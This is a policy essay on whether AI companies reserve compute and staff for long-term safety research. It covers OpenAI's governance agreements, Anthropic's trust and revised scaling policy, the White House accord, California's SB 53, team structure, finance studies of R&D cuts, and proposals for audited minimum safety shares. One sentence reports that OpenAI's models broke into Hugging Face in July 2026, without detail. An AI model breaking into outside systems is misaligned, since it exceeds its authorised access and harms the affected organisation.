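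In a company of 1,000 people this would be 50 to 100 employees, and the number would grow with the company. But Anthropic was estimating what a standard would require, and it didn't say for how long. The work also differed from long-term safety research. Security staff protect a company's most valuable property, its models, from thieves and saboteurs, and the company needs that protection whether or not anyone there studies the risks of future systems.

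To be effective, a guarantee would have to count people at work, not approved posts. It would also have to specify what they work on, or a shift towards production like DeepMind's could go unnoticed. It would need a remedy for resignations too, perhaps requiring the company to spend the unused salaries on outside safety research. Universities and public research funders have long used fixed-term grants and posts, but multi-year guarantees for safety research remain untested in AI companies.

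## Commitments made by boards, trusts and agreements with governments

OpenAI's managers could refuse the Superalignment team's requests for compute without anyone's permission because the 20 percent commitment was neither a board rule nor a term in an agreement with a government. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given directors, trustees or public officials some power over safety, but most of that power is over decisions such as whether to release a model, not over budgets, which managers control.

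Power over decisions protects operational safety work better than it protects speculative research. A committee that can block a release can withhold approval until staff finish the safety tests. It can't use that power to stop managers from taking 300 chips from people studying models that may exist in five years, because there is no release to block.

### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

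OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later set up a business under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it proposed to end that control. Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, supervise charities in their states and could have fought the plan in court. In October 2025 both allowed a revised version, with conditions. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the corporation's directors. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

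The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power. It can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and see the same information as its directors.

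OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) makes these powers hard to remove. The company must sign a contract giving the committee the right to approve actions relating to safety and security, and the nonprofit must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. But none of its 28 paragraphs sets a share of compute, a research budget or a number of safety staff. A promise of compute on the same terms would have been far harder to break than the one OpenAI made in 2023.

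One clause might indirectly help safety researchers. It requires the company's directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests. If dividing chips between safety research and products counts as a safety issue, directors voting on it would have to ignore the revenue the chips could earn. But they may never vote on it, since OpenAI's managers divided the chips at quarterly budget meetings when the Superalignment team existed. The committee's remit also refers to model development and deployment, which fits tests of the next model better than research on much later models.

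The agreement also requires the company to provide staff, models or technical support free of charge when the nonprofit reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit needs, its board decides. The agreement doesn't mention compute, but its list of resources is open-ended, so the board could request compute for long-term safety research and the company would have difficulty refusing. However, the clause reserves nothing in advance and presumably covers the nonprofit's own projects rather than those of the company's safety teams.

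If OpenAI's nonprofit board asked the company for chips, largely the same people would be making and receiving the request. In November 2025 all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that had opposed the original plan. Stockholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. A director who favoured expensive research over products would have to consider the risk of removal.

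The coalition thought part-time directors couldn't realistically oversee a company with thousands of employees, and wanted the committee to have full-time staff and outside experts. It also noted that an unpublished document from September 2024 apparently describes the committee's powers in full, so outsiders can't tell whether those powers extend to budgets. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

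Pausing training can free chips for safety work, at least for a while. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and shifted resources towards safety. But OpenAI has not said that the committee ordered the pause, and much of the safety effort went into monitoring current models.

Christiano, an experienced safety researcher, joined the committee the next month. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near future, and that he did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. A member with these views might well ask how many chips the long-term researchers have, but the public would learn the answer only if OpenAI published it. Christiano wants people to judge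 AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

In the restructuring, the Foundation received about 26 percent of the company's stock, then worth about $130 billion. OpenAI announced that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to two areas, health and "technical solutions to AI resilience". Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025) summarised these as health and AI safety. But resilience can also mean helping society cope with AI, which need not involve research on controlling future systems. OpenAI did not say how it would divide the money or when it would pay it out.

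If half of the $25 billion went to AI resilience over ten years, grants would come to $1.25 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. That would be a huge sum for universities and small research groups, but it would not give OpenAI's own safety teams any more compute.

Once the Foundation has paid a grant for outside research, OpenAI's managers can't take the money back when a product launch goes well, and the recipients don't need the company's permission to publish. But outside researchers usually can't study unreleased models or see how a company trained them, and DeepMind's safety team cites that access as a reason to work in-house. Grants are therefore a poor substitute for internal research that depends on such access, even if a company can point to them when asked about its own safety budget.

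The Foundation also has a conflict of interest when it chooses grants. Not For Private Gain warned that it might avoid research that could reveal costly risks in OpenAI's models, and prefer programmes that teach people to use ChatGPT. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to additional stock if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition feared that the warrant would give the Foundation a reason to favour speed, and might bias the committee that decides on releases.

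A pledge of a fixed dollar amount, like a share of the compute that OpenAI had in July 2023, shrinks relative to the company as it grows. The $25 billion pledge was equal to 19 percent of the Foundation's stake in October 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). At that valuation, the Foundation's 26 percent stake would be worth $364 billion if new investors had not diluted it, and the pledge would equal only 7 percent of the stake.

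### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, influences the company by electing directors. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, hold a special class of stock that at first let them elect one of five directors and later, in steps, a majority of the board. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Paul Christiano was one of the original five trustees but left in 2024.

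The trust has no published power over research spending. Trustees can elect directors who care about safety research, those directors can choose a chief executive who agrees with them, and the chief executive can tell managers not to reassign the researchers' chips. But the trustees can't set a budget or reverse a transfer. Anthropic agreed to notify them of certain major corporate actions, but lending 300 chips to a product team for six weeks is very unlikely to qualify. Even if they heard about the loan, replacing a director would be far out of proportion to it and would probably happen after the six weeks were over.

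The trustees' influence would be more useful if the directors adopted a rule on compute. For example, the rule could reserve at least 6 percent of research compute for safety, the share that Anthropic reported for a week in July 2026, and require the trustees' consent for any reduction. Without the consent requirement, the directors could repeal the rule at their next meeting. Stockholders might still be able to bypass the trustees, because under the terms that Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of them could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement.

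### The safety policy that Anthropic revised

Anthropic's board has already changed a commitment with much higher stakes than a share of compute. The company's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Management needed the board's approval to change the policy, and the board had to consult the trust. In February 2026 the company adopted a version that dropped the firm promise to pause. Anthropic now says it would delay development under narrower conditions, mainly if it was leading the AI race and its leaders saw a significant risk of catastrophe. The new version also introduced regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals.

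Anthropic gave several reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. In its policy, the company argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also said that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had been slow to act on AI safety.

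Critics thought the change defeated the policy's purpose. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause. They called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute has long wanted aggressive action, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers still ranked Anthropic first of nine companies, with a C+. Chris Painter of the evaluator METR warned that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

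Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one company would achieve less than a pause by all of them. But competition was easy to foresee in 2023, and a commitment that lapses when rivals press ahead gives little protection in the situation it was meant for. A commitment to reserve a share of compute would be easier to keep, because giving up 6 percent of research compute is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping development. The board could still lower the share by arguing that the company needs the chips to keep up with its rivals.

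Because the policy was formal, Anthropic had to publish the new version, and critics could compare it with the old one line by line. By contrast, OpenAI's managers had refused the Superalignment team's requests in private.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" here refers broadly to AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

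webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of control that the accord calls for at each company. The company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that problems are fixed, and an independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them.

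Each signatory agreed to form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee by the same date. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

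Neither the accord nor the list of deadlines sets a level of resources. A three-person team or an auditor on a contract of a few weeks could meet the December deadline. All four layers also concern models that a company is training or using now, so it could comply in full without doing any speculative research.

The deadline could even take people away from that research. For example, a company with 60 safety researchers might need a team of 15 by 31 December. Hiring 15 specialists in a few weeks would be difficult, so managers might keep the company's promise to the White House by transferring 15 researchers who already know the models, a quarter of the research staff.

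Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and the accord allows for the measures to become law later. The companies could use those meetings to agree on a minimum share of compute for safety research. For now, the auditors' job is to assess whether the controls work, so checking how a company uses its chips would be an extra task.

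### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, lets the state penalise AI companies for breaking their own published safety rules. It took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, covering matters such as testing, security and internal governance. If it doesn't, the state attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require companies to spend anything on safety research.

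Suppose a company's framework promised that at least 5 percent of the compute it used each quarter would go to research on catastrophic risks from future models. If demand surged and managers cut the share to 3 percent for a quarter, the attorney general could sue the company for failing to follow its framework. If the company had meanwhile told the public that it was meeting the target, that could be a separate violation, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

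The penalty would be small compared with the value of the chips. If the company spent $50 billion a year on compute, two percentage points would be worth $250 million in a single quarter. A penalty of $1 million would be 0.4 percent of that, and even $1 million for each day of the quarter would total only about $90 million. The lawsuit might worry executives more, because the attorney general could demand the internal records of who used which chips. SB 53 also protects employees who report violations, but only those responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents, which might exclude researchers who study distant risks.

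The company could avoid all this by changing the framework before it cut the share. SB 53 allows companies to revise their frameworks but requires them to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The managers could lower the figure to 3 percent, cite the surge in demand and move the chips legally. The researchers would still lose their compute, but the company could not cut it as quietly as OpenAI did.

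Executives have little reason to write a share of resources for safety research into their SB 53 framework, since the law doesn't require one and a precise number would expose them to a lawsuit. They could put it in a voluntary policy instead. Anthropic, for example, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that is separate from its framework for complying with SB 53. But the law also bans materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so a company that abandoned a voluntary share would be taking a legal risk if it kept claiming to meet it.

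The wording would matter as much as the choice of document. If OpenAI had put its 2023 promise into a framework under SB 53, a court would have had to settle how much compute the company owed, and by when, before deciding whether the company had broken the promise.

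## Whether a separate unit is easier to cut

Boards and governments have so far let AI companies decide whether to give their safety researchers a separate unit or embed them in the groups that build models. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all closed separate units between 2023 and 2026, but those closures are weaker evidence than they appear to be that embedded researchers would be safer from cuts.

### The argument for embedding

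A separate unit's salaries and chips appear in one budget, so an executive who needs money or chips can see what closing the unit would free up. If 20 safety researchers instead work across five model-building groups, someone has to find them in five budgets before cutting them.

The unit also has few natural defenders, because no product group depends on speculative research. So it often relies on one senior person to argue for it, as the Superalignment team relied on Sutskever. If that person leaves or falls out of favour, a single decision can end the unit. If the same 20 people were spread across five groups, an executive would have to persuade or overrule five managers to cut them all.

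The weakest part of this argument is the claim about product groups. No product needs speculative research, whichever team the researchers are on. A manager who takes in someone studying deception in future models doesn't need that study for the next release. The manager may well keep the researcher but change the topic, in which case embedding wouldn't protect the research.

Merging a safety team into the wider research organisation might, however, improve relations between researchers. After OpenAI did this with its Superalignment researchers in May 2024, several safety experts told The Information that keeping the team separate might have been a problem all along, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Capability researchers who see a safety team as a rival for chips have a reason to oppose its requests. But critics had some grounds for suspicion, because the new structure,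 according to the same article, seemed to put more power directly under Altman.

### The argument for separation

A company that closes a named unit has to explain the decision to its staff, to reporters and sometimes to senators, but it can move embedded researchers to urgent work without announcing anything. Suppose 40 safety researchers work in eight groups of five. Before a launch, each group's manager asks two researchers to help with testing for three months. The company has now taken 40 percent of its safety researchers off long-term work, although no manager moved more than two people and the organisation chart hasn't changed. If launches come every quarter, the researchers may never return to long-term work.

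People in a separate unit can also add up their resources, while an embedded researcher sees only one group's allocation. The Superalignment team knew roughly how much compute it was getting, and its leaders could complain about the amount.

Something similar can happen to the research itself. OpenAI reportedly divided the work of its Preparedness team among existing teams in 2026. Nobody appeared to lose a job, but "no single team now holds the whole picture", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Embedding may not last, either. OpenAI put its safety organisation under a research lead twice in less than two years, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. The company must therefore have separated at least some of the work in between.

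### How other companies cut research

Finance researchers have studied for decades how companies treat research budgets under pressure. A standard reference is Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal's *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005). It draws on a survey of finance executives, with responses from 401 companies and a response rate of about one in ten, and on long interviews with another 20 executives.

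Eighty percent of the respondents said they would cut discretionary spending, such as R&D, advertising and maintenance, to meet an earnings target. The question covered all three together, so the figure doesn't measure willingness to cut research in particular. Fifty-five percent said they would delay a new project even if the delay cost the company some value.

The survey also asked about an invented project that would return 16 percent a year at a company whose capital cost 12 percent, but would take ten cents off this quarter's earnings per share. On average, respondents put the chance of going ahead at 80 percent if the company could still meet analysts' forecasts, and at 59 percent if the project would make it miss them. Technology companies were more likely than others to give up the project.

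The finance chief of a research-intensive company described a "disinvestment trigger". If earnings fell below the range the company had led investors to expect, it postponed R&D projects, including ones it expected to be profitable. If earnings came in above the range, it spent the surplus on R&D. Another executive pointed out that auditors can question a company's accounting but can't readily challenge a spending cut made in the ordinary course of business.

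In *The Influence of Institutional Investors on Myopic R&D Investment Behavior* (1998), Bushee looked at what companies did rather than what executives said in a survey they would do. He selected companies that faced a fall in earnings between 1983 and 1994 and could have reversed it by cutting R&D. Companies were less likely to cut R&D when institutions, such as pension funds, owned more of their stock, but more likely to cut it when institutions that traded frequently owned a very large share.

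Bushee calls these fast traders "transient" investors. In a summary of his research, *Identifying and Attracting the “Right” Investors* (2004), he classifies 31 percent of institutions between 1983 and 2002 as transient. One of them sold almost 75 percent of its portfolio every quarter. An investor who expects to sell within months gains little from research that pays off in ten years.

*The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) found a similar pattern in newer data on about 1,500 listed American companies from 1990 to 2018. R&D grew 4.4 percentage points less at companies that just met analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that just missed them. Spending on buildings and equipment did not clearly differ. Accounting rules may explain this, because companies subtract R&D from profits immediately but spread the cost of equipment over years. Terry warns that the comparison does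 not prove that forecasts caused the cuts.

Some cuts are sensible. Managers may overspend on research because they enjoy running large programmes, and Terry estimates that short-term pressure raises a company's value by about 1 percent by restraining them. *Market Valuation of Decreases in R&D Expenditures* examines 3,594 large cuts between 1975 and 2005 and finds that the companies' stock then beat expectations by about 0.9 percent a month for five years. The most likely explanation is that these companies had been spending too much on research with poor prospects.

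But stockholders' gains are a poor guide to the value of safety research. Terry also finds that the pressure slows economic growth slightly, because society gains more from research than the company that pays for it does. The gap is probably wider for safety research, since most of the people who would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe are not the company's stockholders.

Mezzanotti and Simcoe's *Research and/or Development?* (2024) is the finance study closest to the question of speculative research, because it separates research, which produces new knowledge, from development, which applies it to products. It uses American census data on companies that had to refinance debt during the 2008 financial crisis. For every extra 50 cents of long-term debt falling due per dollar of cash, companies cut research by about 14 percent. Development fell by 1.5 percent, too little to distinguish from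 no change. Research did not recover quickly, and over the next three to five years the more exposed companies produced 16 to 19 percent less innovation, as measured by citations to their patents.

The estimated cut to applied research was larger than the cut to basic research, which has no particular use in view. If companies under pressure dropped whatever takes longest to pay off, they should have cut basic research more. Mezzanotti and Simcoe give more weight to rivalry as an explanation, because a company that stops developing products falls behind its competitors. They also find that development costs more to interrupt than research.

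Despite its name, capability research at an AI company is more like development in this respect, because a company that falls behind a rival's model loses customers. Speculative safety research has no such protection from cuts. This weakens the case that embedding safety researchers in other groups would be enough, because moving a researcher does not make a rival's progress relevant to the research.

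Mezzanotti and Simcoe also mention that companies may manage research centrally and do development inside business units. If so, the separate laboratories lost the most in 2008, but they were also doing the work that competition protected least. The study can't show how much of their loss came from being separate.

Evidence on budgets favours some separation. *Firm Boundaries Matter* (Seru, 2014) compared companies bought by conglomerates with companies whose planned mergers had failed. The acquired companies then produced fewer and less novel patents, especially when the buyer actively moved money between its divisions. Conglomerates with more novel research also tended to have decentralised R&D budgets. Sharing a pool of compute is much like moving money between divisions, so the result is a reason to give researchers control of their own allocation, whether or not they are in a separate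 unit.

### How far AI companies resemble these firms

Microsoft, Meta and Google are listed companies with quarterly results, like the companies in these studies. But OpenAI was still private when it closed its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams, so it had no quarterly earnings forecast to meet. Anthropic was also private during the week for which it reported its safety compute, four months before it listed its shares in November 2026.

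Managers in Graham and colleagues' survey wanted to save money, while managers at AI companies often want chips instead. Moving chips from research to customers brings in revenue without changing the compute bill, and it requires a change to a job queue rather than layoffs. About two thirds of the R&D cuts in 2008 came from labour costs, and a company that has dismissed its scientists can't quickly replace them. AI companies can therefore cut research faster than these firms could. They can also restore it faster, provided the researchers haven't left.

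AI companies with strong finances may still cut safety research. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) models managers who know that a setback is temporary and underinvest to raise earnings and look strong. Companies with clearly strong finances have no need to do this. OpenAI and Anthropic attract plenty of capital, so the model would predict few cuts made to impress investors. But the model leaves out chip shortages, the more relevant pressure, which money can't relieve for several months.

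The finance research is therefore a better guide to which work companies cut than to how much they cut. In the 2008 data, computing companies reduced R&D while those in life sciences and chemicals hardly did, so the size of the effect varied widely even among conventional companies.

### The cases compared

The table includes both safety teams and groups that worked mainly on current products. "None known" means the company made no public promise to reserve resources for the group.

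| Group | Structure | Type of promise | Commercial pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment | Separate unit | Share of compute secured by July 2023 | Products competing for scarce chips | Reportedly 1 to 2 percent of compute; closed after ten months |
| Microsoft, ethics and society | Separate unit | Spoken assurance that the team would continue | Rush to release OpenAI's models | Cut from about 30 people to 7, then closed |
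| Meta, Responsible AI | Separate unit | Statement of continued investment | Race in generative AI | Closed about a month after the statement |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Separate unit | None known | Fundraising and planned restructuring | Closed when its head resigned |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Separate unit | None known | Rapid growth | Closed after about 16 months |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | Separate unit, later divided by subject | None known | Expected stock market listing | Closure disputed; assessments continued |
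| Google, AI responsibility | Separate unit | None known | Late Gemini models | About 90 posts kept, but moved to global affairs |
| Google DeepMind, AGI Safety and Alignment | Named team inside a research laboratory | None known | Pressure to deliver Gemini | Grew to 30 to 50 people by 2024; more work on current models |
| Anthropic, safety research | Draws on a shared pool of compute | None known | Severe shortage of chips | About 6 percent of R&D compute in one week; trend unknown |

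Every group in the table that closed was a separate unit. But four of the nine rows are OpenAI teams under the same chief executive, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four. The table also has no clear example of embedded research with a known outcome over several years. Anthropic isn't a clear example because it has published only one week's figure, and its researchers may be in separate teams even though their chips come from a common pool. DeepMind's safety team has its own name and leaders and has grown, so separate units don't always close.

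Visible cost explains little about the staff cuts, because the closed teams were far too small for their salaries to matter. It better explains the Superalignment team's trouble, because that team had a claim to a fifth of the company's compute, which was large and easy to see. The idea that a separate unit needs a patron fits what happened to Superalignment and AGI Readiness, but Preparedness survived after its founder was transferred in 2024.

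Being useful to products seems to protect safety work better than it protects the teams doing it. Microsoft and Meta closed their teams even though the teams worked on problems in current products, and said that others would do the work. OpenAI kept assessing its models for dangerous capabilities after Preparedness reportedly ended, because it needed the results.

The evidence also weakens the argument for separation. No company in the table is known to have reopened a unit because of criticism, and OpenAI closed AGI Readiness five months after the outcry over Superalignment. Bad publicity evidently deterred companies less than defenders of separation would hope. Keeping a unit intact may not preserve its usefulness either. Google kept its responsibility team together when it moved the team into global affairs, but employees feared that the move would make it harder to spot risks and cybersecurity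 threats in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

### Why closures dominate the record

When a company closes a separate safety team, reporters have a team name, a date and former members to call, but they have no event to report when an embedded researcher gradually spends less time on long-term work.

At ordinary companies, public announcements can miss many R&D cuts. *Market Valuation of Decreases in R&D Expenditures* observes that cuts receive "scant, if any, attention" in the press, and cites a study of R&D announcements from 1979 to 1985 that found no announcement of a pure reduction. Yet over about three decades, more than 30 percent of listed companies with R&D data reduced their spending. Researchers could find these unannounced cuts because American accounting rules require listed companies to disclose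 total R&D every year, but no such rule covers safety research.

Suppose the industry has ten separate safety teams and ten embedded ones, and four of each lose most of their resources within two years. If reporters hear about all four cuts to separate teams but only one of the cuts to embedded teams, the public record will show four times as many cuts to separate teams, although the risk was the same. Separate teams that survive also attract little attention, so readers may not learn that six did.

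A closure also reveals earlier losses. The Superalignment team's refused requests became public after its leaders resigned, and might have stayed private if the team had continued with 2 percent of the compute. A count of closures therefore exaggerates the danger of separation compared with embedding. Nobody outside the companies knows how much embedded research has been lost, so this doesn't show that embedded research is in greater danger.

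### Mixed designs

A company could embed its safety researchers in model-building groups but reserve compute for them. The researchers would see new models early, and their colleagues couldn't take their compute to meet deadlines. Reserving compute would not protect the researchers' time, however.

Suppose 20 embedded researchers have a quota of 2,000 chips, and their managers move ten of the researchers to monitoring for six months. The quota stays the same, but the remaining ten can't use all of it. Managers will want to borrow the idle chips, or run the monitoring on them and call it safety research. To prevent this, the company would have to define which work may use the quota and reserve some of the researchers' time, perhaps four days a week.

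If the head of the product group approves jobs on the reserved chips, someone with a product deadline still controls the compute. A head of safety research outside the group could instead hold the quota and decide the researchers' pay and promotion. Each researcher would then have two bosses, who would sometimes disagree. The company would also have recreated part of a separate unit, with a visible budget and a single leader whom it could remove. But it would find it harder to describe a cut as a routine reorganisation, because employees can check the quota.

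A company can also keep a separate team and place its members temporarily with the groups that build models. DeepMind's Deep Alignment group works with the Gemini teams in a similar way. Temporary placements keep the access that Google's responsibility team feared losing. They could become permanent, so the team would need the right to call people back on a fixed date.

An embedded team with a quota held outside the product group looks like the best of these designs for research that depends on new models. Research that needs only older models gains less from embedding, and a separate team with its own quota would be simpler. Mezzanotti and Simcoe's results suggest that the quota matters more than whether the team is embedded or separate, because competitive pressure would not protect the research in either case.

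### Structure or leadership

OpenAI had separate units, and its leaders turned down a safety team's requests. Anthropic has a shared pool, and its founders started the company because they were worried about AI. If Anthropic's safety researchers have done better, that could be due to the pool, the founders or neither. Telling these apart would require a case where the structure changed and the leaders stayed, or the reverse.

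DeepMind may provide a way to separate the effect of a safety team's structure from the effect of a change in leadership. Kavukcuoglu took over daily control from Hassabis in August 2026, and there has been no report of a change to the AGI Safety and Alignment team's structure. If the team's share of compute fell sharply over the next year, the change of leader would be a more likely cause than the structure. OpenAI reorganised its safety teams in July 2026 but kept the same chief executive. However, its models broke into Hugging Face that month, which would have shifted effort towards monitoring under any structure.

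A surge in demand at a company with both kinds of team would be a better test. Suppose the surge takes a fifth of all research chips. If, under the same executives, the separate team loses 40 percent of its chips and the embedded researchers lose 20 percent, structure probably made the difference. If both lose 20 percent there and both lose 50 percent at a rival with a similar surge, leadership is the better explanation. The test would require records, starting well before the surge, of the chip-hours each team requested and received and the time its members spent on speculative research.

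Even these records might not show whether separation leads to cuts. Executives may put the research they value least in separate units, which would lose more chips even if separation had no effect. Seru dealt with a similar problem by comparing completed mergers with failed ones. A similar study here could compare safety teams that a company reorganised with teams it planned to reorganise but didn't for unrelated reasons, such as the sudden departure of the executive in charge. Only the companies know whether they have such cases.

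## Proposals for minimum shares checked by auditors

A company that reserves chips for safety research may fall behind rivals that don't, and outsiders can't check whether it keeps its word. Several proposals from 2026 try to solve both problems by setting the same minimum share for all the leading companies and having auditors examine their records.

### A third of research budgets

The best-known proposed minimum is older and did not call for auditors. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. It cited estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. The paper's 25 authors included the modern AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The journal Science published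 it in May 2024.

The proposed third of research budgets could go to a wide range of work. This included speculative safety research, such as interpretability, supervising systems that can produce false but convincing answers, and studying failures that researchers had so far seen only in theory or in the laboratory. It also included tests for dangerous capabilities, defences against misuse, risk assessment, and work to reduce bias and reflect the values of different populations. Microsoft's ethics and society team and Meta's Responsible AI team would both have qualified. A company could therefore meet the minimum without doing any speculative research.

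The one-third minimum applies to money, which pays for salaries as well as chips, so it would protect research that needs many people and little compute. Bengio and colleagues set no deadline and proposed no way to check the spending. They wanted governments to require outside audits, with on-site access from the start of a model's development, but the auditors would look for dangerous capabilities rather than examine budgets.

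Anthropic voluntarily reported that it used about 6 percent of its research compute for safety during one week in July 2026. The one-third share proposed by Bengio and colleagues is more than five times as large. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic excluded work that improved both safety and capabilities, while Bengio and colleagues did not.

### 70 percent for customers, 25 percent for safety

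In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that the US government set minimum shares of compute. It drafted its ideas in less than a week and called them tentative. A week before the proposal, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the government to support tools for "pacing" AI development, or deliberately controlling its speed.

In the proposal's main example, each company would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research. Capability research takes 64 percent in Dean and Larsen's invented example, so a company like that would have to cut it by more than 90 percent. The proposal is therefore mainly a way to slow AI development, and it would protect safety research as part of that.

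The rule would protect safety research well, though. When a product draws more users than expected, managers usually look to research for chips. They could take them only from the 5 percent left for capability research, because both minimums would still apply during the surge.

Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check the shares. They would only have to confirm that the company had published a project's code and outputs, not judge whether the project was really about safety. Suppose a company uses 1,000 chips for a month and finds a cheaper way to train models. Keeping the method secret would give it a lead over its rivals, but if it had to publish, they would get the method without paying for the chips. The company would therefore do better to keep such experiments within its 5 percent, and outsiders would notice if it used the published share for obvious capability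 research.

This incentive has limits. A company may still profit from publishing a method that works best on its own models, or that it can use months before anyone else. Having to publish everything can also make the safety research worse, because researchers may avoid using the company's newest code and algorithms in their experiments and so may learn less about the models that matter most.

The AI Futures Project suggests a compromise in which companies would publish all results, and all code except for exemptions approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and would have to make sure any progress on capabilities was published. The government would start with a minimum share of about 5 percent, adjust the rules until they produced safety research without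 much capability progress, and then raise the minimum to perhaps 25 percent. The group also recommends that the government and companies run pilots now, with minimums of 5 to 20 percent.

Requiring companies to publish the work they do with the reserved share would also keep most operational safety work out of it. A company would not want to publish its misuse filters, because attackers could study them for weaknesses, so it would have to run them on other compute. That would leave more of the reserved share for speculative research.

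The AI Futures Project describes an alternative that would let companies keep the required safety research private. Auditors would then have to verify that the research was about safety and estimate how much each company would gain from using any capability findings in its own models. The government would adjust the minimum according to those estimates. This would protect sensitive results, but it would depend on auditors' judgement, which the publication rule was designed to avoid.

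### Verified compute allocation disclosures

Any minimum share requires someone to establish how a company uses its compute. In November 2026, Lifland proposed verified compute allocation disclosures as a first step. He argues that nearly every rule for slowing AI development needs them, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that auditors don't know about. Hidden chips would also inflate the share a company reports for safety research. If a company has 100 units of compute and gives 20 to safety research, the true share is 20 percent, but it can report 25 percent by hiding 20 of the other 80 units.

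Measuring compute is easier than determining whether it was used for safety research. A brief by the United Nations (2025) lists the amount of compute, and its division between training and inference, among the things that inspectors can verify now or in the near future. But safety researchers and capability researchers both train and run models, so auditors would need more detail to tell their work apart.

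A week after Lifland's proposal, Dean and Larsen published a detailed scheme for the disclosures. Under the scheme, the company first logs every job run on its chips, with the chip-hours, chip type, time and person or account responsible. For a research job, it also records the code and datasets. AI agents now start many jobs themselves, so the log links each job to the agent that launched it. For work done for customers, the company records which model ran and whether the output later became training data. It keeps no transcripts for customers whose data it has agreed not to store.

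The company then converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as Nvidia H100 hours, and uses both AI and human reviewers to classify the jobs. Anything that improves capabilities counts as capability research, even if it also improves safety. The company also estimates how much compute is idle.

Next, it publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Such frequent reports would reveal small diversions of resources from safety research. If managers borrowed 300 of a safety team's 1,000 chips for six weeks, the loan would show up in three or four reports in a row.

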